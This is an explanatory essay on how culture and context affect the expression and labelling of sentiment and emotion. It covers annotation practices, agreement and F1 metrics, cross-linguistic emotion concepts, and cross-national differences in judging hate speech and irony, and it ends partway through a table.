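# How culture and context shape the expression and reading of sentiment, and how language models perform across languages

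## What does a sentiment label record, and how are systems scored?

Sentiment analysis uses computers to judge what attitude or feeling a piece of text conveys. In the simplest version, a program classifies a message as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use such programs on comments about their products, and psychologists and literary scholars use them on more text than anyone could read. The programs learn from examples that people have labelled, so culture matters because people don't all find the same feeling in the same words. Language matters too, because most of the research has gone into English and a few other languages with plenty of digital text.

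*British subtext* (Smith, 2019) reported a YouGov poll in which 68% of Britons took the phrase "With the greatest respect" to mean that the speaker thinks you are an idiot. Among Americans, 40% read it that way, while 49% took it to mean "I am listening to you". A British annotator (a person who reads texts and assigns labels to them) would therefore probably mark the message negative, while an American one might well mark it neutral or even positive. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the poll was a lighthearted one based on an internet meme and respondents chose between ready-made translations, but giving the message a single label still requires deciding whose reading counts.

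### Whose feeling is it?

Sentiment, in the narrow sense, is whether a text conveys a positive, negative or neutral attitude or feeling. These categories are coarse, since a furious message and a grieving one are both negative. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers took up emotion classification to make finer distinctions. A common set of emotion categories, from the psychologist Paul Ekman, is anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

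Other researchers use scales instead of categories. For *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had people rate about 10,000 English sentences on three scales: valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), arousal (how calm or activated it is, which some psychologists call "activation"), and dominance (how much control a person seems to have over the situation). Rage and despair are both low in valence but differ widely in arousal. A positive/negative/neutral label roughly divides the valence scale into three parts and leaves out arousal.

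Annotators also need to know whose feeling to label. Writers put only some of what they feel into words, and readers may feel something quite different from what they think the writer felt. Buechel and Hahn borrow the example "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it may have felt nothing in particular, and readers in Rome and Paris will react differently. *BHAAV* (2019), a collection of sentences from Hindi stories, has a similar example in a line about Pakistan losing a cricket match to India. Its annotators were told to label the emotion that an unbiased narrator would want to express. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it removes the national difference that a student of culture would want to see.

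The wording of the question therefore matters a good deal. *Persona-E²* (2026) asked annotators "How would you feel when reading this event?", which collects evoked feeling. EmoBank asked about the writer in one task and about the "average reader" in another. Individual ratings correlated slightly better with the group average in the reader task (0.63 against 0.61), but their absolute differences from it were also larger. All the raters were in the UK, the US, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, so they presumably had in mind an average reader from one of those countries.

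Most emotion datasets record perceived emotion, meaning the emotion most readers think the writer felt. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts with pictures from the people who had written them and asked those writers what emotion each post expressed. Three readers then judged each of 1,440 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, readers scored 0.57 with one another and 0.47 with the writer. For joy, they scored 0.82 with one another and 0.58 with the writer. Taking the readers' majority vote raised overall agreement with the writer only to 0.48. Pooling readers' judgments makes a label more stable, but on this evidence it does little to bring the label closer to what the writer meant.

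### From messages to a working system

*AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) collects more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages. Twitter's language filter recognised only one African language, Amharic, so the team searched by place name. A search for "Lagos" returned tweets in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English. The team also searched for common words and emotional words, and native speakers removed tweets that didn't belong. Searching for emotional words keeps neutral tweets from dominating the sample, but it probably also favours tweets that express feeling openly.

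For most of the languages three native speakers then labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. The result is the gold label, the single label that counts as correct when researchers train or score a system. Where all three annotators chose differently, the team threw the tweet out, so the most contested messages never reach the test. (The team did publish the individual labels as well, and some methods keep several labels per text.)

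Rules for merging annotators' ratings can be less obvious than a majority vote. In *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, annotators rated each emotion from 0 to 3. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it above zero and the average rating is above 0.5. If five people rate the anger in a message 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 0.6 and the gold label includes anger, although three of the five saw none. If the 2 were a 1, the average would be 0.4 and the label would not include anger.

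Once researchers have gold labels, they usually start from a pretrained multilingual model, which has already learned general patterns from a large amount of text in many languages. They can *fine-tune* it by showing it labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the gold labels. Or they can *prompt* a large language model by describing the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leave the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that prompted models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, did well at positive/negative/neutral but did worse than fine-tuned models on finer emotion categories.

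### Two scores, worked through

Kappa is a score for the annotators. Suppose three people label 100 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. On 60 tweets all three agree. On 30, two agree and one dissents, so one pair of annotators in three matches. On the last 10 everyone picks something different. Observed agreement is the share of matching pairs:

(60 + 30 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.70

Some of that is luck, since people choosing at random among three labels would match a third of the time. Free-marginal kappa takes the luck out and rescales, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

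(0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55

Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Fleiss' kappa, a common one, bases the estimate on how often the annotators used each label. If 80% of all their labels were neutral, 10% positive and 10% negative, the expected chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and the same 0.70 agreement would give a kappa of just 0.12. AfriSenti uses the free-marginal version because uneven label frequencies can lower versions like Fleiss' even when annotators mostly agree. It reports values between 0.40 and 0.75 for every language except Oromo, which is lower. The choice is defensible, but annotators who carelessly marked nearly everything neutral would also score high on it. Agreement figures for two languages can be compared only if both come from the same formula.

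Macro-F1 is a score for the system. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one class is rare. For example, 100 messages might include 60 neutral, 30 positive and 10 negative ones. System A gets every neutral and positive message right but labels all the negative ones neutral. System B gets 52 neutral, 26 positive and 8 negative messages right. It labels the other 8 neutral messages positive, and the other 4 positive and 2 negative messages neutral. System A has the higher accuracy, 90% compared with 86%, even though it identifies none of the negative messages.

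For each class, precision is the share of the system's answers in that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. It equals twice the number of correct answers in the class, divided by the sum of the number the system put there and the number that belong there. Macro-F1, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines it, is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a class of ten negative messages counts as much as a class of sixty neutral ones.

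| | F1, neutral | F1, positive | F1, negative | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 0.64 |
| System B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 86% | 0.86 |

Accuracy puts A ahead. For a company that wants to find complaints, A is useless.

Two different formulas are called "macro-F1". One calculates an F1 score for each class and averages the scores. The other averages the precisions and the recalls across classes, then combines those two averages into a single F1 score. Suppose 95 messages are neutral and 5 are negative, and a system labels 5 of the neutral messages neutral and everything else negative. It is right on 10 of the 100 messages. The first formula gives 0.10 and the second gives 0.53. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the first and points out that the choice of formula can change which of two systems scores higher.

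### Four places where a gap can arise

Suppose a system scores 0.80 on English and 0.55 on Hausa (invented figures). The gap could come from differences in how people express feeling, how annotators read it, how much text in each language the model was trained on, or how the researchers computed the score. More training text would help with only some of these.

If speakers of one language tend to soften criticism with politeness, both people and models will have less evidence of sentiment in their messages. Even perfect labels and unlimited data would not remove this difference, because it comes from how the speakers express themselves.

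Annotators bring their own associations to a text. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) notes that people in some parts of the world may see dating and alcohol much more negatively than people elsewhere. But disagreement between annotators often has causes other than cultural difference. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three research assistants labelled the emotions in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and diverged substantially, though all were native English speakers in similar fields of study. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that agreement (kappa) fell from batch to batch in a project labelling tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The best predictor of agreement was whether the annotators had worked at the same time. The linguistic complexity of the tweets did not predict agreement, so a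 low kappa for Setswana is not by itself evidence about the language.

When a model scores low in a language, people usually think first of its limited exposure to that language in training. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training models. In the BRIGHTER experiments, the multilingual model mDeBERTa scored low on Igbo, Yorùbá and Emakhuwa (a language of Mozambique), none of which appear in its training corpus.

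F1 scores can differ between two languages even when a system reads both equally well. Suppose a system catches 80% of negative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest in each language. If 300 of 1,000 test messages are negative in one language, F1 for the negative class is 0.83. If only 40 of 1,000 are negative in the other, it is 0.53. Differences in the labels can also create gaps in scores. Hindi, Marathi and Tatar had the best results in BRIGHTER, which Muhammad and colleagues found unsurprising because the Tatar messages and most of the Hindi and Marathi test messages carry only one label each. In the other languages, a system more often had to find several emotions at once.

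### Culture, country and language

Language, country and culture are different things, but studies regularly use one to stand for another. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 378 papers on culture and language technology and found that 72.8% used language as the main stand-in for culture, while 22.2% used a country or region. An earlier survey, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), covered 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. It also notes that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, by region, religion, class, profession and so on, and draws on different ones in different situations.

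Language is an imperfect substitute for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of the same question asked in Spanish by a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires. Swahili is spoken in both Tanzania and Kenya, and the "Lagos" search found five languages in one city. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can stand for its dominant culture, but acknowledges that for French this means France far more than Senegal. It also notes that Egyptians may well give their opinions online in English.

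Researchers cannot sample "a culture" directly, so they need a proxy, and the language of a text is always available. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows", which seems fair. The problem arises when researchers turn a result about tweets in Spanish into a claim about how Hispanic people feel.

People who share a country and a language can still read the same sign differently. *The “Slightly Smiling Face” Emoji in WeChat* (Li, 2025) describes a 2021 comparison of how two age groups use this emoji on the Chinese messaging app. Both groups used it about equally often, but older people tended to read it as friendly or happy, while younger people tended to read it as sarcastic or even disgusted. If a project hired only students to label WeChat messages, its gold labels for Chinese could easily mark an older person's friendly goodbye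 as negative.

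## Do emotion words and expressions mean the same thing in every culture?

Older and younger WeChat users disagree about what a smiling emoji conveys, but they presumably have much the same idea of friendliness. People from different cultures may not share the same emotion concepts. If the concept behind "anger" varies between languages, translating an emotion label for a new group of annotators can change what they are labelling. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much these concepts vary, mostly using evidence from faces, voices and single words.

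### Two theories about emotion words

Basic-emotion theory holds that humans share a small number of distinct emotions, such as anger and sadness, which evolved in the brains of mammals. Its supporters, including Paul Ekman, draw on Darwin and compare these emotions to primary colours, with all other emotions derived from them. On this view, languages have words for anger and sadness because everyone feels these emotions. The theory allows for cultural variation but doesn't predict it.

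Constructionists think anger has no dedicated structure in the brain. On their account, the body produces broad states that differ in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they feel) and arousal (how activated or calm), and people learn from those around them to interpret some of these states as anger and others as sadness. Constructionists therefore expect emotion concepts to vary with a society's history, but they expect valence and arousal to matter everywhere because every human body produces them. The two camps agree that some part of emotion is universal, but disagree about whether that part includes categories such as anger and sadness.

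The classic evidence for universal categories comes from photographs. Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, each collected pictures of faces whose emotions Americans agreed on, showed them to people in other countries and asked which emotion label fitted best. As Masuda, Ellsworth and colleagues recount in *Placing the Face in Context* (2008), people in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa recognised the same feelings. A simpler version, matching faces to stories, also worked with people in New Guinea who had had very little contact with Westerners.

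Asking people to choose from a list of emotions can make cultures seem more alike than they are. Someone who must choose between anger, fear and joy can match a scowl to "anger" without having a concept much like the English one. Jackson, Watts and colleagues point out in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019) that studies with forced choices or a training phase have found universal recognition, while studies with fewer constraints have found more variation.

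### Comparing 2,474 languages

Jackson and colleagues studied vocabularies instead of faces. A language *colexifies* two concepts when it uses one word for both. For example, Persian *ænduh* covers grief and regret, and *dard*, in a dialect of the Caucasian language Dargwa, covers grief and anxiety. Languages often colexify concepts that their speakers find similar, so they are more likely to use one word for water and sea than for water and sun.

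The team's database covers 2,474 languages and 2,439 concepts, 24 of them emotions. The team built a network of the emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. Two emotions are linked if at least one language in the family uses the same word for both, and the link is stronger when more languages do so. The team then used an algorithm to look for clusters of emotions that are more strongly linked to one another than to the rest.

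To compare two families, the team calculated how well their clusters matched, using a score called the adjusted Rand index. Like kappa, it allows for luck: 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means a match no better than chance. It works by counting pairs. Suppose, in a simplified example, that family A groups anger with envy, fear with anxiety, and grief with regret. Family B also groups anger with envy, but leaves fear on its own and puts anxiety with grief and regret. Six concepts make 15 pairs. A groups 3 of those pairs together, B groups 4, and they have 2 in common. Chance would give 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8 pairs in common, and the formula uses the average of 3 and 4 as the maximum:

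(2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = 0.44

Moving one concept out of six is enough to bring the score down from 1 to 0.44.

The real families averaged 0.09. Concepts with no links can artificially lower the score, so the team also took a stricter sample of only the comparisons where the match was better than chance, which averaged 0.22. Colour terms, tested the same way, scored 0.35 in the full sample and 0.41 in the stricter one. The comparison is useful because many flaws in the word lists or the method would presumably have affected colours too. It also counts against the analogy with primary colours, since languages agree much more about colour than about emotion.

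Anxiety is closely linked to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but more closely linked to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Anger is linked to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian family, which includes Malay and Tagalog.

Language families that are geographically close tend to group emotions more similarly, as constructionists would expect if neighbours borrow ideas and share ancestors. The correlation between distance and similarity was only −0.26, or −0.29 in the stricter sample, so distance accounts for about 7 or 8% of the variation in similarity.

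The language families have valence and arousal in common. Two hundred people online rated the emotion concepts on six qualities: valence, arousal, dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether the emotion makes a person approach or avoid things. The team used these ratings to predict which emotions cluster together, then removed one quality at a time to see how much worse the model fit. Removing valence worsened the fit most in 13 of the 19 families that could be analysed this way, and removing arousal did so in the other six. On the team's measure of lost fit, valence averaged 324, arousal 209, and none of the others more than 36. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster, though some Austronesian languages use one word for "pity" and "love".

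A basic-emotion theorist can reply that people may use one word for two distinct concepts. English speakers say they love their children and love pizza without confusing the two feelings, and nothing in the data shows that Persian speakers can't tell grief from regret. Jackson and colleagues concede that language may be an imprecise measure of experience. The objection seems a good one against conclusions about what people feel. It is much less relevant to labeling text, because annotators and models work with words, and emotion words don't correspond exactly across languages.

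### Rating the same words in different countries

Networks of shared words give only a rough idea of how pleasant or intense a particular word is. To measure this more precisely, psychologists collect affective norms, which are lists of words with average ratings from many people. The best-known list is the Affective Norms for English Words, made in the United States. For *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)* (Huerta-Chavez, Llamas-Alonso and Angulo-Chavira, 2025), three bilingual judges translated the list and 753 Mexicans rated 1,028 of the words, with about 65 people rating each. The raters used rows of cartoon figures to show how pleasant a word felt and how aroused and in control it made them feel. The table gives the correlations between their ratings and those from four other countries.

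| Mexican ratings compared with | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Portugal | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Spain | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Argentina | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Careless answers can't explain the low figures for arousal, because the arousal ratings from two random halves of the Mexican raters correlated at 0.89, and those from Mexican women and men correlated at 0.82. Language alone doesn't explain the low figures either, since the Mexican arousal ratings are closer to those from Portugal than to those from Spain.

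Much of the difference seems to come from pleasant words. In the original ratings, Americans tended to find both very pleasant and very unpleasant words arousing, while the Mexican raters found unpleasant words arousing and pleasant ones rather calm. Huerta-Chavez and colleagues suggest that cultures differ in how intense they find things, but they acknowledge that people have trouble understanding the arousal scale. Its calm end covered "relaxed" as well as "apathetic" and "sleepy", so someone who reads "holiday" and feels contented could reasonably choose it. Some of the gap between 0.50 and 0.90 may therefore come from the questionnaire.

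The high valence correlations also need careful interpretation, because a correlation ignores overall level. If Mexicans had rated every word a full point lower than Americans did, it would still be 0.90. Earlier adaptations in French, German, Italian, Polish, Turkish and Finnish also found that valence ratings matched the English ones well and arousal ratings less well, but most of these are European languages, so we shouldn't assume 0.90 for Hausa or Thai. Word meanings can also vary between countries that share a language. *Pasta* is food in Mexico, while in Spain and Argentina it's also slang for money.

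### What people show and what they would like to feel

People who feel the same emotion may show it to very different degrees. A group's *display rules* are its norms about which emotions to show, when and how strongly. *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* (Zhang and Pell, 2022) reviews some of the evidence. At Olympic prize ceremonies, athletes from cultures that stress relationships within the group masked their expressions more than athletes from cultures that stress the individual. Chinese leaders smile more calmly than American leaders. Expression also differs within East Asia, even among babies. In one comparison, Chinese babies smiled and cried less than both European American and Japanese babies.

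Observers can allow for display rules when they judge someone else. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist David Matsumoto and colleagues, Americans and Japanese rated how strong a facial expression was and how strongly the person felt. Americans assumed that people with intense expressions felt less than their faces showed, while Japanese participants assumed that people with weak expressions felt more. A reader who makes the same allowance with text might take a mildly worded complaint seriously.

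The finding may not be very robust, however. Zhang and Pell repeated the design with voices, testing 24 Canadians and 23 Chinese people living in Montreal, and both groups thought speakers felt at least as strongly as they sounded. The study is not conclusive, because the sample was small and the Chinese participants had been abroad for about a year on average. It is still a reason not to build a standard correction for "Asian restraint" into a sentiment system.

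Cultures also differ in which feelings they value. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes *ideal affect*, how people would like to feel, from *actual affect*, how they do feel. Her questionnaire asks how much people feel excited, calm, sad and so on in a typical week, and how much they would ideally like to. In 2006 Tsai and two colleagues reported that European Americans valued excitement more, and calm less, than Hong Kong Chinese did. They argued that American culture encourages people to influence others, which takes energy, while East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, which takes calm attention.

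*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested these ideas using the individual answers of more than 31,000 people from 124 datasets. Cultural differences were larger for ideal affect than for actual affect, in other teams' data as well as Tsai's own. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did. The finding about calm held up less well. European Americans have come to value calm more since the early 2000s, so cultural differences measured then may no longer exist. The team had suspected this change, and had listed financial crises, political polarisation and social media among the possible reasons.

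Not all group-minded societies prefer calm to excitement. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk*, a comparison of Japan and Brazil, people in Latin American settings value excitement over calm because they build relationships through lively expression. A reader who expects happiness to sound excited may mistake happy messages from people who prize calm for neutral ones. A language model may make the same mistake, since some lean towards high-arousal emotions.

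Some feelings are partly positive and partly negative. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* recounts research in which people were asked to describe positive emotions. Americans mostly mentioned the good side, while Japanese people were more likely to mention a bad side as well. *Two Sides of Emotion* (2017) measured the positive and negative aspects of six basic emotions separately, and found that Americans and Canadians saw the emotions as more purely positive or purely negative than Chinese and Koreans did. If the only labels are positive, negative and neutral, none of them fits such mixed feelings well.

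### One face, four bystanders

Most face experiments show a single face on a blank background. Masuda and colleagues suspected that this suits Western viewers better than Japanese ones. In interviews for another study, some Japanese participants (probably no more than a fifth) but no Americans had said they couldn't tell what a lone person was feeling without knowing the situation.

The team therefore drew cartoons of five children, with one boy in front of the other four. The boy and the group each looked angry, sad, happy or neutral, in every combination. Thirty-nine American and 36 Japanese students rated how angry, sad and happy the boy in front was, from 0 to 9. The team told them to judge him by his face.

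American students' ratings barely changed with the faces around the boy. They gave the happy boy 7.4 for happiness when the other children looked happy and 7.3 when they looked angry. Japanese students gave him 7.1 and 5.9. Their ratings of the other two emotions also shifted, but by less. The sad boy's sadness fell from 7.2 among sad children to 6.5 among happy ones, and the angry boy's anger fell from 7.9 among angry children to 7.3 among happy ones.

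The team's other results suggest that the Japanese students actually saw more of the group, and didn't just think it proper to take the group into account when answering. In a memory test, they spotted 66% of new expressions on the background children, compared with 41% for the Americans, although both nationalities were equally bad at noticing new clothes. In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that Japanese participants looked more at the surrounding people. Viewers may look for different things even within a single face. Yuki, Maddux and Masuda (2007), in *Are the windows to the soul the same in the East and West?*, found that Japanese participants gave more weight to the eyes and Americans to the mouth.

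The participants were students at two universities looking at cartoons, so the exact effect sizes mean little, but the pattern is informative. The angry children around the happy boy changed how happy he seemed to Japanese students, though he still looked fairly happy to them. Text annotators often see one message without the conversation around it. Removing that context might hurt the judgments of readers who rely on it more, but this is a guess until someone tests it with messages.

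### Do people read their own group best?

Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, pooled the existing studies and found that people everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance levels. They did better, by 9% on average, when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group, as we would expect if each culture has its own habits of expression. The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those that lived in the same country or telephoned each other more. Members of majority groups were worse at reading minorities than minorities were at reading them.

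Elfenbein and Ambady explain the in-group advantage by proposing that cultures have emotion "dialects", small learned variations on expressions that humans largely share. A rival explanation is that people try harder with their own group. Sauter (2013), in *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, tested both with laughs, sighs, cheers and similar sounds. Thirty Dutch listeners identified the emotion better from Dutch sounds than from Namibian ones, even though they couldn't tell where the sounds came from. In a second experiment, Sauter told listeners that sounds were Dutch or foreign, sometimes wrongly, and only the true origin made a difference. That counts against the effort explanation, at least for these sounds. But the dialects can't be very local, since Dutch listeners did no better with Dutch sounds than with British ones.

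In a later, larger study with faces, *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) showed muted video clips to 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese adults. Each person saw 64 clips, half of them Dutch and half Chinese, and chose one of eight emotions for each. In half the clips people posed an emotion, and in the other half they recalled a real event from their lives. The team, which included Sauter, predicted that both groups would do better with clips from their own culture, but the results did not support this.

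With posed expressions, Dutch viewers scored about five percentage points higher than Chinese viewers on the Dutch clips, and also two points higher on the Chinese clips. Both groups found the Chinese clips easier. With spontaneous expressions, Dutch viewers scored two points higher on the Dutch clips, and the groups were about level on the Chinese ones.

Cong and colleagues would have wrongly found an in-group advantage if they had run only half of this experiment. If they had used only Dutch clips, the Dutch viewers would have scored higher than the Chinese viewers, and if they had tested only Chinese viewers, those viewers would have scored higher on the Chinese clips than on the Dutch ones. Matsumoto raised this objection to Elfenbein and Ambady's meta-analysis in 2002, arguing that every group has to judge every other group as well as itself. Cong and colleagues' results support his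 argument.

These results don't rule out the dialect theory. The Dutch viewers' lead on posed expressions was about three points larger for Dutch clips than for Chinese ones, which roughly fits a small dialect effect on top of a general Dutch lead. For spontaneous expressions, however, that difference was not statistically significant. Cong and colleagues suggest that the Dutch viewers led overall because Westerners more readily assume that a face shows a single inner emotion, which helps on a test that allows only one answer. The Chinese clips may have been easier because the people in them made bigger expressions.

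The evidence for an in-group advantage is better with voices. Laukka and Elfenbein found this advantage when they pooled 37 studies in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*. Zhang and Pell found it in both Canadian and Chinese listeners, using nonsense sentences so that listeners could judge only by tone of voice. On an accuracy score corrected for guessing habits, Canadians got 0.77 for English and 0.53 for Mandarin, while Chinese listeners got 0.78 for Mandarin and 0.62 for English. Both groups did worst with Hindi, which neither knew, although native Hindi listeners had also found those recordings harder.

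The advantage may grow with how much of a form of expression people have to learn. Babies cry without being taught, but people have to learn how annoyance sounds in their language. Writing is entirely learned, so written messages could show a larger advantage than faces do.

### What this predicts for text

Polarity, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, should carry over between languages better than intensity or fine emotion categories do. Valence is the strongest feature shared by emotion vocabularies across languages, and the most stable of the three word ratings. Arousal also matters in every language family, but people in different countries don't necessarily find the same words arousing.

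This difference matters for sentiment programs that look words up in a list of ratings. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) note in *From Text to Thought* that word-count methods of this kind have focused almost exclusively on English. If a team translated an English list for use in Mexico, the correlations above suggest that the American valence ratings would account for about 81% of the variation in the Mexican ones (0.90²), but the American arousal ratings for only 25% (0.50²). The translated list would be adequate for separating complaints from praise but poor at finding the angriest complaints.

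Problems with emotion categories can start in the instructions to annotators. If the annotators' word for "anger" also covers some of what English speakers call hate, they will correctly apply the label to different messages than English speakers would. A model trained on English labels would then score lower because its labels differ from theirs.

Fine emotion categories are harder to identify than polarity in any language, and even people from the same country agree less about arousal than about valence. A test of the prediction should therefore compare how much each score falls when a system moves to a new language. It would count against the prediction if a system fell from 0.80 to 0.65 on polarity but only from 0.60 to 0.55 on emotion categories (invented figures), with similar amounts of training data and equally consistent annotators.

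Ratings of single words can also miss the polarity of a phrase. None of the words in "With the greatest respect" is unpleasant, but most of the Britons in the YouGov poll took the phrase as an insult.

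## Do people from different cultures read the same message differently?

Everyone in the YouGov poll about "With the greatest respect" judged the same words, which isn't the case in most cross-cultural comparisons. If Hausa tweets get more negative labels than English ones, the reason could be either the writers or the annotators. But when people in several countries label identical posts, any difference in the labels comes from the readers.

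The difference still may not be cultural. Two people from the same town often disagree about a tweet, so small groups from any two countries will sometimes disagree by chance. It is evidence of a cultural difference if they disagree more than groups that mix nationalities at random. Most of the large studies asked about hate speech, offensiveness or irony rather than whether a text was positive or negative, but these judgments are closely related to sentiment. For example, a reader who misses the irony in "great job" will mistake a complaint for praise.

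### Hate speech and offensive comments

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts labelled by people from Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American collection and found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for hateful words for local groups, suggested by people in the four countries outside the US. Five people from each country marked every post as hateful or not, and the majority decided that country's label.

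All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 83.7% for Australia and the UK to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

Lee and colleagues then checked how much of this disagreement was due to nationality. For each post, they drew two groups of five at random from the 25 labels, ignoring country, and compared the two majorities. Over 100,000 repetitions, the mixed groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% for national groups. Nationality therefore added about two percentage points on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa. The effect is too large to be chance, but most of the disagreement would have occurred regardless of nationality. The 56.2% figure on its own makes the countries look much more different than they are.

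Even the seven points may not be entirely cultural. Singaporeans agreed with one another less than annotators in any other country did (0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, compared with 0.46 in the US), and an unstable majority label will match other countries' labels less often. Lee and colleagues also hired the Singaporeans and South Africans through different companies. Hiring can't explain everything, though, because the British and American annotators also came from different companies and still agreed more than the mixed groups did. Countries further apart in cultural distance, an estimate of how much two societies' norms differ, tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66), but five countries make only ten overlapping pairs.

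Some of the differences probably reflect what readers knew. One post was a racist joke that makes sense only to readers who know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Majorities in four countries marked it as hateful, but the South African majority did not. Australians and Britons considered a complaint about the attitude of Malays hateful, but Singaporeans, who live with Malays as neighbours, did not. Two members of the team examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and judged that sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics, but they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons.

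*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments, and every comment got at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. The study then measured how much people from the same region agreed with each other and with people from other regions.

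North Americans had an agreement score of 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with people from other regions. For sub-Saharan Africans, the scores were 0.14 and 0.10. In the region that includes China, both scores were 0.09, so being from the same region made no difference. All of these scores are low, partly because the team chose many comments that had divided earlier annotators. We can learn little from them about ordinary comments, but comparing agreement within and across regions is still useful. Sharing a region raised agreement by 0.04 at most, and people from the same region still agreed very little.

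Davani and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire about moral values, such as caring for others and respecting authority, and sorted them into six groups by their answers. Agreement within one group was 0.18, higher than within any region. Agreement within another was 0.07, lower than its agreement with outsiders. Shared values predict shared judgments for some people, but they can't reliably replace nationality as a predictor.

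Comments about gender, sexual orientation and religion divided the regions most. One comment that blamed feminism for transgender athletes offended most raters in North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries, but not most raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or the region around China. A simple contrast between Western and Eastern cultures would not predict this split. Some of it may be due to chance, with as few as three raters per region, especially since the researchers chose this comment as an extreme case.

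Raters could also answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this about 6% of the time, compared with 2 to 4% elsewhere. Americans probably do not find English comments harder to understand than people in China do. Instead, people reading a second language may be less willing to admit confusion, or may not notice that they have missed something. Some apparent cultural differences in these ratings could therefore come from guessing.

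Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) used crowdsourced ratings to reach the conclusion in their title, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. CREHate and D3CODE later supported it.

### Irony and sarcasm

Irony might be more likely to divide readers from different countries, because they have to work out that the writer means something other than what the words say. For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected 3,000 pairs of a post and a reply from Ireland, the UK, the US, India and Australia. They asked 74 people from the same countries to judge whether the replies were ironic, with about five people per reply. At least one person disagreed with the others on more than 66% of the replies.

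Frenda and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels from each nationality and each age group, then counted how often two models gave the same answer. Models for different nationalities gave the same answer on 88 to 97% of the test replies, compared with 71 to 87% for models for different generations. The oldest generation included only three people. Without them, the range for generations is 79 to 87%, which is still below the range for nationalities.

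This evidence is indirect, and it may understate national differences. The percentages aren't corrected for chance, and most of the replies weren't ironic, so two models that rarely labeled a reply ironic would often agree. The team also couldn't find annotators living in India, so it used Indian nationals living elsewhere.

*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 18,778 replies in nine languages, with 506 annotators. Its English part is practically the same data as EPIC, so the two don't count as independent evidence. The study used a polarisation index, which is high when each group agrees internally but the groups disagree with one another, and compared the real groups with random groups of the same sizes. The table gives the percentage by which the real groups were more polarised than the random ones, for the five languages where nationalities could be compared.

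| Language | By nationality | By generation | By gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | 16.9% | 12.4% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
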